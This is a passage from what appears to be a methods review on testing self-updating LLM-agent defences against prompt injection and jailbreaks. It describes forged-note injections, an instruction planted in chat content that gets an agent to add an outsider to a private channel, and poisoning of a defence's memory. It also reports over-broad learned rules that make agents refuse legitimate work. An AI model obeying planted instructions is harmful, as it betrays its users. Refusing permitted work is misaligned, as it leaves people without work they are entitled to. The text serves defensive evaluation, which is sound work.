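In the table, the second run of the old rules recorded eight more successes than the first, but far more than eight episodes may have ended differently. If 34 attacks succeeded only in the first run and 42 only in the second, for example, then 76 of the 400 episodes changed outcome under identical rules. Someone comparing the runs attack by attack would then see 34 that appeared to be fixed.

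The team should label the two copies separately, as if they were different versions, and put both through the whole procedure, including the judge. If one copy consistently does better, the test is at fault. For instance, the second copy might always start with a mailbox that the first has altered. One repeat gives only a rough idea of the noise, so the team should run several if it can.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, checked whether a change of hardware alone affected a filter that scores each prompt from a model's internal activations and flags it if the score reaches a fixed threshold. They ran the same model on two types of graphics processor and compared the activations at 17 layers. Only one layer matched exactly, but the filter's false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer. They had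 registered in advance a rule that the activations must be nearly identical, and when the check failed, they reran the affected experiments on one type of processor. For a team testing a defence, the change in the false-positive rate matters more than the change in activations, because tiny internal differences are harmless if attacks succeed equally often. However, the check covered only one model, and small differences have more chances to grow in a long agent episode.

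### Does any added text help?

A model may become more careful just because someone has added a block of text headed "security rules". To test for this, use a sham update with the same heading, number of rules and length as the real one, but with rules about unrelated topics such as date formats and greetings. For the office assistant, the sham lowers the ASR from 30% to 25%. About 5 points of the real update's 18-point fall would then come from added text of any kind, and the other 13 from the content of the new rules. The 5 is a rough figure, because two runs of the old rules differed by 2 points.

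A team that only has to decide whether to release the new rules doesn't need a sham, since an attack that fails because of extra text has still failed. The team does need one if it wants to claim that the assistant has learned from past attacks, or if it is about to pay for a system that writes such rules automatically.

When an update retrains a model, the closest equivalent to a sham update is the same amount of training on ordinary data. Shire and Kim trained copies of Mistral 7B, an open model, for 25, 100 and 400 steps on either general instructions or safety data. They then measured how far the frozen filter's false positive rate had moved from its 1% target. On a logarithmic scale, the rate moved 5.5 to 5.8 times as far after training on one of the safety datasets as after the same number of steps on general instructions. Additional training alone therefore explains only a small part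 of the change, though each figure comes from a single training run.

To show that SED's gains come from its memory and not from a longer prompt, Le and colleagues added the parts of the memory one at a time and measured the attack success rate after each. AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming are programs that keep revising a jailbreak until it works, and RedCode is a set of risky coding tasks.

| Memory | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming | RedCode |
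|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 50.0% | 95.6% |
| Records of past attacks | 42.3% | 19.7% | 25.6% |
| Policies written from the records | 28.1% | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Policies grouped under general rules (full SED) | 17.8% | 7.8% | 11.3% |

They argue that the last two steps condense the memory. Policy writing turns many recorded attacks into one rule, and grouping merges related rules. If the memory's length were responsible for the improvement, condensing it should have made the defence worse, but the ASR kept falling.

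This argument is reasonable for the last two steps, but most of the improvement came from the first, which went from no memory to records of past attacks. That step accounts for about 70% of the total fall for AutoDAN-Turbo, 72% for X-Teaming and 83% for RedCode. The argument doesn't apply to the first step because it adds records to a prompt that had none.

Even for the later steps, a smaller library doesn't necessarily shorten the prompt. SED caps the number of policies it retrieves, whatever the size of the library, and grouping adds the general rules, so the final step may well lengthen the prompt. Counting the words in each variant's prompt would show how the length changed.

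Besides length, the way SED introduces its policies might explain some of its gains. A fixed passage headed "Mandatory security rules" tells the model that the rules come from attacks that got past its safety checks and that it must consider them before it answers. A good sham for SED would keep this passage and follow it with irrelevant policies of the same length and layout. If the ASR stayed near 98% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the gains would be due to the content of the real policies. Another arm could use the passage alone. The ablation makes it less likely that length explains all of SED's gains, but it can't replace these arms.

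### Could the same model do it as a plain guard?

SED's judge is the agent's own base model, so the stored policies would add little if that model could already recognise an attack when asked to look for one. To test this, Le and colleagues ran GuardAgent on the same base model. GuardAgent is an existing defence that checks each proposed action against a fixed safety specification and blocks it if it seems unsafe. AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded in 87.8% of cases and X-Teaming in 47.4%, far more than with SED.

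So using the model as a guard, at least in this way, does not reproduce SED's results. But the two defences differ in more than their memory. GuardAgent looks at one action at a time, whereas SED's judge reads the whole episode after it ends. Le and colleagues credit SED's advantage both to reading whole episodes and to accumulating policies, and this comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. A closer control would give SED's judge its usual instructions and the conversation so far, and let it block the next action without storing anything.

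The office assistant's team could do the same by keeping the old rules and asking the model, before each email goes out, whether the user wanted it sent. In the invented results, this lowers the ASR to 22%, while the new rules lower it to 12%. The team should also compare how much each option costs and how many legitimate emails it blocks.

### When the model changes too

Companies seldom change only the rules. A release may also bring a new base model, new tools, different settings or a new test harness, and any of these can change the ASR. Shire and Kim's main experiment shows how large an effect a new model can have when the defence stays the same. They trained their filter on one version of a model, set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, and froze both. They then replaced the model with its successor and ran the same prompts through it. They did this for 16 public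 updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for 18 comparisons in total.

The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts flagged, came from replacing the base version of Mistral 7B with the version trained to follow instructions. The filter also caught more harmful prompts, 79.1% instead of 39.6%. If a company had released new filter rules on the same day as this model change and tested them only on attacks, it would have concluded that the rules had doubled detection.

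Nearly all of that apparent gain came from the filter flagging more prompts of every kind. When Shire and Kim reset the threshold so that the filter again flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 35.1% of the harmful ones, slightly fewer than before the model changed. In another case, when Mistral's instruction-following model went from version 0.1 to version 0.2, the frozen filter's detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, so a useful new rule released the same day could have looked like a failure.

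A common measure of a filter's quality is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This measure changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. It would not have revealed any of this, because it depends only on the order of the scores and cannot show that many harmless prompts have crossed a fixed threshold. A before-and-after test therefore has to use the defence with the settings it will have in service.

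A new model often combines several changes. In Shire and Kim's study, updating the instruction-following version of Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 also inserted a default block of system text, and several other updates changed the model's configuration. Shire and Kim don't separate the effects of these changes from those of the new weights. They report that the false positive rate doubled in eight of nine comparisons in the first phase of the study, but doubled or halved in only three of nine in the second. The phases differed in both the kind of update and the format of the prompts, so we can't tell from these counts which of the two made the difference.

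Other additions are easier to overlook. In one set of tests, Le and colleagues gave every defence an extra guard that could block unsafe tool calls. This keeps the comparison between defences fair, but the guard may account for part of SED's lead over the undefended agent. If an update also adds a new tool, such as calendar sharing for the office assistant, attacks that use the tool cannot succeed against an old version without it, so the team should give both versions the tool or report those attacks separately.

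### Separating the model from the rules

Suppose the supplier did replace the office assistant's model between March and May, and the team can still run the old one. It can then run every combination of model and rules on the same 400 episodes in the same week:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 120 (30%) | 72 (18%) |
| New model | 80 (20%) | 48 (12%) |

The March and May reports contained only the top left and bottom right cells, which differ by 18 points. The other two cells show that the new rules and the new model both contributed to this drop. The new rules lower the ASR by 12 points with the old model and by 8 with the new one. The new model lowers it by 10 points under the old rules and by 6 under the new ones.

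There is no single correct way to divide the 18 points. If the team counts the rules first, the rules get 12 points and the model gets 6. If it counts the model first, the model gets 10 and the rules get 8. The order matters because the new model already resists some of the attacks that the rules would have stopped. The rules remove 40% of successful attacks on each model, so their smaller point reduction on the new model doesn't mean they suit it less well.

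The bottom row is the right comparison for the release decision because the company will run the new model either way, and on that model the new rules lower the ASR from 20% to 12%. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the team can still measure the effect of the rules this way, but it has only the stored figure from March for judging the effect of the model.

The new rules could also improve results with the old model but worsen them with the new one. Rules written from the old model's mistakes may do nothing for a model that makes different ones, and a filter tuned to the old model may start blocking ordinary work, as Shire and Kim's did. A team that tested the new rules only on the old model would miss these problems.

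With four changes instead of two, testing every combination takes 16 arms. Starting from the complete new version and putting back one old part at a time takes only five, or six with the complete old version, but the separate effects may not add up to the total. In APPA's case, removing the branches lowered task completion by 31.5 points, and removing the suggested remedies lowered it by 53. Kravchenko and colleagues warn that the two losses interact and cannot simply be added, which would leave almost nothing of the original 88%. If two parts seem likely to depend on each other, the team should test that pair in all four combinations and put back the old versions of the other parts one at a time.

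## Keeping the episodes that shaped the update out of the test

The office assistant's team wrote its new rules after reading transcripts of attacks that had got through. Those transcripts covered only eight of the 20 injected instructions. When the team separates these eight from the other 12, the 18-point fall looks quite different:

| Injected instructions | Episodes | Successes, old rules | Successes, new rules | Fall |
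|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 behind the update | 160 | 72 (45%) | 6 (3.75%) | 41.25 points |
| The other 12 | 240 | 48 (20%) | 42 (17.5%) | 2.5 points |
| All 20 | 400 | 120 (30%) | 48 (12%) | 18 points |

In total, 72 fewer attacks succeed under the new rules, and 66 of those involve instructions that the team had already read.

The 41-point fall supports the claim that the update closed the holes the team knew about, which is useful because attackers reuse what works. The only evidence that the update stops unfamiliar attacks is the 2.5-point fall, which is six fewer successes in 240 episodes. Two runs of the same old rules differed by eight successes in 400 episodes, or 2 points.

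The 18 points are an average of the two, weighted by how many instructions of each kind happen to be in the test. If a share s of future attacks uses the known instructions and the rest behave like the other 12, the expected fall in percentage points is

41.25 × s + 2.5 × (1 − s).

In the team's test, 40% of attacks use a known instruction (s = 0.4), which gives a fall of 18 points. If only 10% of future attacks use one, the fall is about 6 points.

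The two groups started with different success rates. The team studied the eight because they had succeeded often, so the other 12 left less room for improvement. But that difference can't explain why the update removed 92% of the successes in the first group and 12.5% in the second. To get comparable groups, the team would have had to draw the eight at random before reading any transcripts.

### How test episodes leak into an update

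Update episodes are those from which a team or a program wrote, learned or tuned the update. Held-out episodes had no part in making or choosing it. Leakage occurs when information from the test episodes reaches the update, so that the test overstates the improvement. It can happen even if no episode appears on both sides:

| What the update and the test share | Example for the office assistant |
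|---|---|
| An episode | The test reruns the very attack that prompted a rule |
| A near-duplicate | The same email asks for the invoices with a different outside address |
| A template | A new goal appears inside the same fake note from the user |
| An injected instruction | The request for the invoices moves from an email to a calendar entry |
| A campaign | One attacker sends a dozen emails in a week, with varied wording and goals |
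| A setting | The team picks the filter threshold that gives the best test result |

Shared templates are easy to miss because the attackers' goals differ. In the transcripts that Le and colleagues print, the forged note in the AgentDojo bill is almost identical to one in AgentDyn, a second benchmark for prompt injection, except that the AgentDyn attacker wants a pair of running shoes instead of a bank transfer. A rule against such notes could stop both attacks but do nothing about an instruction that seems to come from a supplier.

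Whether a shared template counts as leakage depends on what the test is meant to show. If attackers keep sending the same note with new goals, testing on that note with new goals is fair, but the results can't support claims about attacks that look different.

Tuning a threshold is also a way of learning from data, so Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, kept it separate from the test. Biswas set the threshold of each of three published prompt-injection detectors to flag about 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, then left it unchanged while testing the detectors on other kinds of attack. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. Choosing a new threshold for each dataset could have hidden part of that range, and a company can't do this in service because it doesn't know which kind of attack will come next.

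Correct answers can also leak into the update. Le and colleagues say that SED's judge never receives the benchmark's attack labels, but Noor and Jiang examined the released AgentDojo code and found that it learns from the benchmark's verdicts.

### Why a random split fails

Suppose the team had shuffled its 400 episodes, written the rules from a random half and tested them on the other half. No episode would appear in both halves, but the test would almost certainly contain no instruction that was new to the team. Each instruction occurs in 20 episodes, and the chance that all 20 of those episodes land in the test half is about one in a million. Even if the team wrote its rules from just 40 random episodes, it would have seen roughly 18 of the 20 instructions.

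The resulting error could be large. On the eight known instructions, the new rules removed 11 of every 12 successes. If the team wrote rules from a random half of the episodes and they worked equally well on every instruction in it, the ASR in the test half would fall from 30% to 2.5%. The team could truthfully say it had never used the test episodes, but a new instruction might still succeed nearly as often as before.

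AgentDojo also plants each injected instruction in many user tasks within the same simulated workplace. Anyone who learns from some AgentDojo episodes and tests on others therefore has to put all episodes with the same injected instruction in either the learning set or the test set.

Tasks can leak too. A rule might say that bills never contain payment instructions, which would help only when the user asks the agent to pay a bill. If the team draws eight instructions and ten tasks at random for writing the update, the 400 episodes divide as follows:

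| | 10 tasks used for the update | 10 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **8 instructions used for the update** | 80 update episodes | 80 episodes: known attacks in new work |
| **12 new instructions** | 120 episodes: new attacks in familiar work | 120 episodes: new attacks in new work |

The team should report the three test cells separately. If the rules work in the top right cell but not in the bottom left, they only match particular instructions. If they work in the bottom left but not in the bottom right, they probably depend on details of the tasks. The drawback of this design is that only 120 of the 400 episodes are new in both respects. A team that can make only one kind of split should usually split by instruction, because the attacker chooses the instruction and will change it when it stops working.

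If all 20 instructions sit inside the same fake note, splitting them can't help, because the note will appear in both sets. The team has to write or collect attacks of another kind.

### Leaving out a whole source

Even with separate instructions and templates, the attacks in a test set may share an author, format and style. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much such similarities can inflate a filter's score. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, combined 18 public datasets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts, just under half of them malicious. The filters were simple classifiers that used a language model's internal activations to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones.

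Ordinary cross-validation splits such a collection randomly into parts, in this case five. It trains the classifier on four parts and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been used as the test. Each test part therefore contains prompts from the same datasets as the training parts. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, in which the classifier is trained on every dataset except the one used for the test.

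Fomin used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the same ranking measure that hardly changed in Shire and Kim's study. Guessing gives 0.5, and a filter that scores every malicious prompt above every harmless one gets 1. Fomin pooled the predictions from all the test sets before calculating the AUC. Across four language models, the pooled AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher in cross-validation than in leave-one-dataset-out testing. With Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing, which means the classifier ranked a malicious prompt below a harmless one in 0.4% of pairs in the first test and 8.8% in the second.

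The official test sets that accompany some datasets gave similarly optimistic results. On Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password from a model, the classifier reached 99.5% accuracy when trained on other Mosscap prompts and 79.4% when trained without them, though the two figures come from different samples of Mosscap. On another dataset, safeguard, the difference was only 1.2 points. The bias varies too much for a team to correct an ordinary test result by subtracting a fixed amount.

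One likely cause of the gap is that many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier can often label a prompt correctly by recognising which dataset it came from. A separate classifier could identify the source 96.6% of the time. However, the gap was also present in datasets that mixed the two kinds of prompt, and disabling 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Part of it may arise because a new dataset contains new kinds of attack, which the filter would also face in use.

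One left-out source cannot represent all future attacks. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of tools, the classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of attacks it had not trained on, while the one built on the smallest Qwen model caught none. The office assistant's team could ask two or three outside groups to write attacks without seeing the team's own attacks, and report the result for each group.

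### Dividing the attacks before anyone studies them

Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe how Uber separates the examples used to revise a guard for its customer-facing agents from those used to test it. The guard compares each request and reply with a written list of what the agent is supposed to do. Before anyone revises the list, Uber divides the examples into a discovery pool, which people and programs may study, and held-out pools. Related conversations, near-duplicates and variants from the same attack campaign must stay in the same pool. Uber also limits how many examples may come from any one source, so that a single busy attacker cannot dominate the sample.

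A program then groups the errors in the discovery pool and proposes changes to a draft list. It cannot change labels or approve its own proposal. The draft must pass tests on three held-out pools: clear-cut behaviours that must keep working, adversarial and borderline cases, and examples from live traffic.

The team should split the attacks into discovery and test sets before writing rules, because once someone has read all the attacks and written rules, nobody can reliably say which ones influenced the wording. For the office assistant, the team can record the instruction, template, author and campaign of every attack, put any two attacks that share one of these into the same group, and randomly assign whole groups to discovery or testing. Someone who isn't writing the rules should keep the test groups. The team can tune thresholds and choose prompts on a part of the discovery set reserved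 for this.

Pal and colleagues' published experiments were less strict than Uber's procedure for live updates. They built a benchmark, PAGE, and revised their list after studying its errors on that benchmark. When they tested the revised list on the same messages, accuracy rose from 93.2% to 95.9%. Because this test reused the messages behind the revision, they also split the benchmark randomly into parts and scored each version of the list on a part that had not been used to revise it. With two parts, accuracy still rose, from 92.4% to 96.0%.

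This check has two weaknesses. The less serious is that the old list was scored on one half of the benchmark and the new list on the other, when scoring both on the second half would have been a cleaner comparison. With roughly a thousand messages in each half, chance differences between the halves are unlikely to explain 3.6 points. The more serious weakness is that the two halves may share identical or very similar messages. Of the 2,076 messages built around the four agents in PAGE, only 1,725 are unique, and 582 come from templates with slots for names, addresses and amounts. Pal and colleagues don't say that they kept copies, or messages from the same template, in the same half. The experiment therefore supports a claim about further messages of the kind in PAGE, but is much weaker evidence about new kinds of attack.

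### Testing a defence that keeps learning

In an online evaluation, a self-updating defence such as SED learns from each test episode after the tester has scored it. In a frozen evaluation, the tester saves a copy of the defence and prevents it from learning during the test.

Online evaluation is closer to how such a defence works in use. No episode can influence its own result, because the defence learns from it only afterwards, and the test shows how quickly the defence recovers from a new attack. But earlier test episodes become update episodes for later ones. If the same instruction or template keeps returning, the defence can do well on the rest of the stream after failing only a few times. The order of the episodes also affects the result.

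A frozen evaluation measures the attack success rate of a single version of the defence. The order of episodes does not affect the result, and the tester can use only attacks that version has never been exposed to. This makes it the natural choice for a before-and-after comparison. However, it does not measure how the defence would improve after the first successful attack, so it may underrate a system whose main strength is fast learning.

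Le and colleagues mainly used online evaluation, in which SED started each benchmark with an empty memory and learned from the test episodes as it went through them. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 49.0% without a defence and 0.42% with SED.

A rate of 0.42% means about one successful attack in 240 episodes. SED learns only from episodes that its judge flags as harmful, so unless the judge also flagged many failed attacks, nearly everything SED learned about AgentDojo must have come from a handful of successful attacks. Its policies may be general enough that a few examples suffice, or the attacks may be so alike that one rule against fake notes from the user stops most of them. The online result fits both explanations. To tell them apart, Le and colleagues could let SED learn from half of the injected instructions, freeze its library, and test it on the other half inside a different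 template.

They did run one frozen control on attacks, using harmful requests from the public collection HarmBench. The jailbreak program X-Teaming attacked an agent based on the open model GLM-5.2. SED either learned throughout or stopped learning after the first 100 requests, which left its library frozen. The attacks succeeded on 23.4% of requests without a defence, 13.4% with the frozen library and 9.4% with continued learning. Le and colleagues conclude that a frozen library provides most of the protection.

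They call these rates cumulative over the stream, and the numbers suggest that the stream includes the 100 requests from which the frozen library learned. HarmBench has 320 requests in their tests, and 75, 43 and 30 successes out of 320 give exactly the published percentages. If so, the 13.4% is only partly a held-out result. Let x be the number of successes among the first 100 requests with SED, and assume that the two SED conditions did not differ until the freeze. The rates over the remaining 220 requests are then

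frozen: (43 − x)/220, and still learning: (30 − x)/220.

If x was 10, these rates are 15.0% and 9.1%. If x was 20, they are 10.5% and 4.5%. The published figures don't give x, so the frozen library's ASR on new requests could be from 5.9% to 19.5%. Whatever x was, continued learning lowered the ASR on those requests by 5.9 points, more than the 4-point difference in the cumulative figures. Separate rates for the first 100 and the last 220 requests would show the frozen library's actual ASR on new requests.

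Freezing the library can also be better for ordinary work. Le and colleagues tested a library that SED had learned from harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark of misuse by users, on harmless tasks that SED had not seen. The agent scored 66.9% without the library, 64.7% with the frozen library and 63.1% when SED kept learning during the harmless tasks. SED's judge had misclassified some legitimate work as harmful, and SED wrote rules against it.

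### Membrane's two kinds of test

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates learning from testing more clearly in its evaluation of a second self-updating defence, Membrane. Membrane builds its memory from pairs of requests, one harmful and one superficially similar but harmless. Each entry states when to block a request and when to allow one that resembles it. On HarmBench, Membrane learned from 80 such pairs in a warm-up. The experimenters then froze its memory and tested it on 320 harmful and 320 harmless requests. Depending on the jailbreak method, 0% to 22.3% of the harmful requests got through, and the agent refused 2.9% to 6.1% of the harmless ones.

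This test used new requests but not new jailbreak methods. To test transfer between methods, Choi and colleagues let Membrane learn from one and tested it on another. They scored it by F1, here the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests blocked and the share of harmless requests allowed. On HarmBench, F1 averaged 92.8% when the method stayed the same and 80.8% when it changed. On AgentHarm, the figures were 79.0% and 69.5%. Choi and colleagues describe this as keeping 87% to 88% of the performance.

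That description is too favourable, because a guard with an empty memory already has a fairly high F1. In another experiment, the full warm-up added 32.6 points on HarmBench and 10.7 on AgentHarm. A change of method lowers the scores by 12.0 and 9.5 points respectively. The comparison is rough because the experiments differ, but it suggests that the memory keeps more than half of its benefit on HarmBench and very little on AgentHarm.

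Choi and colleagues also tested Membrane on an unfamiliar method of disguising requests. During the warm-up, Membrane learned from five of six methods. They then sent it a stream that mixed harmless requests with requests disguised by the sixth. Membrane decided on each request before learning from it. The table shows four of the 12 streams. PAP rewrites requests to be more persuasive, FlipAttack scrambles their characters, and ReNeLLM nests them inside other instructions.

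| Benchmark and withheld method | Attacks that got through: frozen → end of stream | Harmless requests refused: frozen → end of stream |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, PAP | 46.6% → 27.0% | 2.5% → 5.4% |
| HarmBench, FlipAttack | 15.0% → 0.7% | 5.0% → 4.8% |
| AgentHarm, PAP | 73.9% → 34.5% | 5.1% → 17.0% |
| AgentHarm, ReNeLLM | 31.2% → 1.8% | 7.4% → 13.0% |

The frozen figures show what happens when the new method first arrives, and the others what happens after Membrane has met it a few hundred times. Both are useful to a company, provided it doesn't present the second as protection against unfamiliar attacks. When FlipAttack had been part of the warm-up, none of its requests got through the frozen memory, compared with 15.0% when it had not. (The memory had also learned from fewer pairs in the second case, 28 instead of 80, so novelty may not account for all of the difference.)

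Choi and colleagues report the end-of-stream figures from only the last part of each stream, over several random orders of the requests. SED's cumulative rates combine early failures with later successes, so the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable. The streams also included harmless requests, and a drawback of learning was that refusals of these rose in 11 of the 12 streams and more than tripled for PAP on AgentHarm.

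If the office assistant used a defence of this kind, its team could save a copy of the stored policies before the stream, after every 100 episodes and at the end. Running each frozen copy on the same held-out instructions would show whether the learned policies also help against new attacks. The online results would show how soon the defence adapts to a repeated attack.

### How a held-out set wears out

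A held-out set is fully independent of the update only the first time a team uses it. After that, the results influence which updates the team keeps, even if nobody reads the test transcripts.

Suppose the team tries 20 candidate updates on the 240 held-out episodes, and each would let through 17.5% of unseen attacks in the long run. If the episodes are independent, the measured rates will vary around 17.5% with a standard deviation of √(0.175 × 0.825/240), or about 2.5 percentage points. The lowest of 20 such results is on average about 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, so the best candidate will appear to let through only about 13%. The team would adopt it and report an improvement of 4 or 5 points that was due entirely to chance. On new episodes, the rate should return to about 17.5%.

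Reusing the held-out set over a series of releases also biases the score. If the team keeps each update that lowers the score and discards each one that raises it, lucky results accumulate, and the score can keep falling after the defence has stopped improving. Reading the failures is worse, because once someone writes a rule against a held-out attack, that attack becomes one of the episodes that shaped the update.

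In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed a partial remedy called the reusable holdout. The analyst can query the held-out data only through a program, which compares the answer from the development data with the answer from the held-out data. If the two are close, the program returns only the development answer, which reveals very little about the held-out data. If they differ, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added, and it allows a limited number of such replies. This lets the analyst ask many more questions before the held-out set becomes misleading.

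The method needs plenty of data, or the noise hides the effect. With only 12 held-out instructions, the office assistant's team would do better to use the held-out set sparingly. It can compare all 20 candidates on the discovery pool and test only the winner on the held-out set. The person who keeps that set can report a pass or a fail, based on a limit fixed beforehand, and record every use. Readers of the final report can then see whether the 12% came from the first attempt or the twentieth.

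Eventually the team has to renew its test set. In one experiment, Pal and colleagues divided PAGE into three parts and used a fresh part for each version of their list. They wrote the third version from the second version's errors on part two and scored it on part three. Accuracy rose from 96.1% to 96.7%, and the share of unwanted messages that got through fell from 5.1% to 2.7%, but wrongly blocked messages rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. Each round used up a third of the benchmark, so a team that updates its rules every month needs a steady supply of new attacks.

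Attacks that have already been used in a test can move to the discovery pool, and new ones can take their place. The new attacks may be easier or harder than those they replace, so the first test on the renewed set has to include the old rules as well as the new ones.

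## Finding flaws that the update process builds into the new rules

Suppose the office assistant's team writes its rules from eight injected instructions, tests them only on the other 12, and includes a rule against sending files to any address outside the company. Most attackers want files sent outside, so this rule would stop many attacks the team had never read, and the held-out ASR would fall. The assistant would also stop sending invoices to the company's outside accountant. A clean split between update episodes and test episodes can't reveal this fault, because the test contains only attacks, and broader rules score better on those.

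### Rules that block legitimate work

Noor and Jiang deliberately produced an over-broad rule with a single attack on an agent protected by SED. They used AgentDojo's simulated version of Slack, a workplace chat service, where the agent can read messages, invite people and add them to channels. They hid an instruction in content the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent, which ran on a Nemotron model, followed the instruction. SED's judge correctly classed the episode as harmful, and SED wrote policies to prevent a repeat. The right lesson was to ignore membership changes requested in untrusted content, but SED could also write a policy that treated membership changes in general as dangerous.

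They tested the agent under three conditions: with no stored policies, with policies from one ordinary attack ("clean"), and with policies from that attack plus the membership attack ("poisoned"). They ran the clean and poisoned conditions ten times each and froze the memory before testing.

| | No memory | Clean SED | Poisoned SED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate membership requests completed | 5 of 5 | 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
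| Unrelated tasks completed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Successful injections | 6 of 6 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

In all ten poisoned repetitions, the agent refused at least one legitimate request. A team that measured only the attack success rate would see 0 of 60 both before and after the bad lesson and would approve the update. Adding a general usefulness check wouldn't help if it contained only the unrelated tasks, because only requests similar to the attack revealed the damage.

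One poisoned episode was enough, and further ones did not broaden the rule. The agent's completion rate recovered to roughly 60–65% as it went on to do harmless work, but the rule stayed in memory and requests to add several people at once still suffered. SED is unlikely to correct such a mistake because it stores only harmful episodes, and the judge does not count a wrongly refused request as harmful. Its success counts may not help either, because if a policy succeeds whenever no harm follows, a policy that makes the agent refuse everything will always count as successful.

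The experiment covers five requests in one environment, all about one kind of permission, and a second batch gave 52% instead of 36%. The attack also works only if the agent follows the planted instruction. GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ignored it, so SED had nothing to learn from. The 36% therefore can't be used to estimate how much legitimate work another defence would block, but the experiment shows that a defence can have a perfect ASR and still cause a serious loss of legitimate work.

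Results for Membrane, the defence that stores both when to allow a request and when to block one, support the same conclusion. When Choi and colleagues removed these paired criteria, the ASR on AgentHarm fell from 25.9% to 19.4%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.3% to 20.5%. The damaged version is better if judged by ASR alone. They also planted false lessons in Membrane's memory. The most damaging set raised refusals to 32.1%, but the ASR did not exceed 2.5% in any of these trials.

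Over-broad lessons also occur outside security. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, gave agents that learn from experience problems with correct but unusual solutions, each warning of disaster if the agent used another method. The agents turned these special cases into general rules. With GPT-5.4 in the agent program OpenClaw, accuracy on mathematics fell from 98.9% to 28.6%. Accuracy on tool-use tasks fell less, from 100% to 96.5%, but the average number of steps rose from 1.3 to 3.1. An over-broad security rule might make the office assistant ask for confirmation before every email. This would not show up in a count of completed tasks, so the team should record steps and questions as well as refusals.

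### Two ways of narrowing the rule

Noor and Jiang tried two remedies. The first is the harmless example described earlier, which they borrowed from Membrane. The second is a check on each proposed policy before SED stores it. A model invents eight legitimate requests of the kind the policy restricts. The policy counts as too broad if it restricts an action regardless of who asked for it, or if a model judges that it would block the invented requests. SED must then rewrite the policy, at most twice, and the new version must still detect the original attack.

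The Nemotron agent completed 88% of legitimate requests with the check, 82% with the harmless example and 52% with neither. No injection succeeded with either remedy. The difference between 82% and 88% is too small to show that the check is better overall, but the agent completed eight of ten requests to add several people at once with the check, compared with three of ten with the harmless example. A single harmless example illustrates only one exception. The model that invented requests for the check never saw the test tasks, but it had to cover certain types of request, including adding several people at once. The check may therefore do worse on types of request that nobody anticipated.

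The order was reversed on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, where completion rose from 44% to 72% with the harmless example and to 60% with the check. These figures are hard to interpret. Noor and Jiang say they counted only two tasks for this model, so ten repetitions would make 20 attempts, but no whole number of successes out of 20 gives 44% or 72%. The safer conclusion is that both remedies helped on both models and neither fully restored normal service.

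Some failures remained even where the policy was right. The policy explicitly allowed requests from the user, but the agent still refused one because it resembled the attack. Reading a rule is therefore not enough to show that it won't cause over-refusal.

### Labels that a deployed system won't have

A benchmark includes a record of which instructions were planted and whether the agent carried them out. If the update process uses that record, the test measures a defence that nobody can deploy, because real attacks come with no such record.

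This is why it matters that SED's released AgentDojo code, as Noor and Jiang found, uses the benchmark's checker to select episodes. Le and colleagues describe the judge's verdict, made without labels, as the only signal for updating the memory. The judge may never see a label, but if another part of the program uses one, the judge's verdict is not the only signal. It is unclear whether the published AgentDojo results came from a version that used the checker.

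The judge can miss a successful attack, which leaves SED without a rule against it, or mistake legitimate work for harm, which gives SED a rule it shouldn't have. A working checker makes neither mistake, so a test that uses one could report a lower ASR and fewer refusals than the same defence would achieve in service.

Building the update twice, once with the benchmark's labels and once without, shows how large this advantage is. Choi and colleagues did this for Membrane. In their online tests, a model from a different family than the guard reviewed each interaction without seeing the labels. Replacing its verdicts with the true labels changed the final F1 on HarmBench by at most 1.6 points for any attack, so the labels hardly mattered there. They may matter more for agents, where the reviewer must find one bad action in a long record.

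A benchmark can also supply information other than labels. In Membrane's online tests, each harmful request arrived with a harmless counterpart from a prepared set of pairs. A deployed system would have to write that counterpart itself, and Choi and colleagues leave this to future work. The office assistant's team should list everything its rule-writer reads and ask where each item would come from in service. If the transcripts have a column stating the attacker's goal, for instance, the team should remove it and write the rules again.

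### False alarms that turn into rules

The update process can produce a bad rule even without an attacker. Noor and Jiang found that SED's judge sometimes classed legitimate but sensitive work as harmful, such as adding an internal colleague to a channel or summarising a restricted channel for someone entitled to read it. Such an episode goes through the same process as a real attack and can produce a rule against that work. Noor and Jiang call this self-poisoning, but don't estimate how often it happens.

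Le and colleagues observed this too in AgentHarm's harmless tasks, where a legitimate goal can involve a step that looks bad by itself, such as paying an investigator through a site on the anonymous Tor network. The judge flagged some of these tasks, and the resulting policies blocked similar ones. By the scores given earlier, the agent lost 3.8 points on the harmless tasks when SED kept learning. It lost 2.2 points with the frozen library, which can be put down to over-broad rules, and false alarms account for roughly the other 1.6. The frozen library held 14 policies, written from 11 harmful episodes, and raised refusals from 0% to 5.1%.

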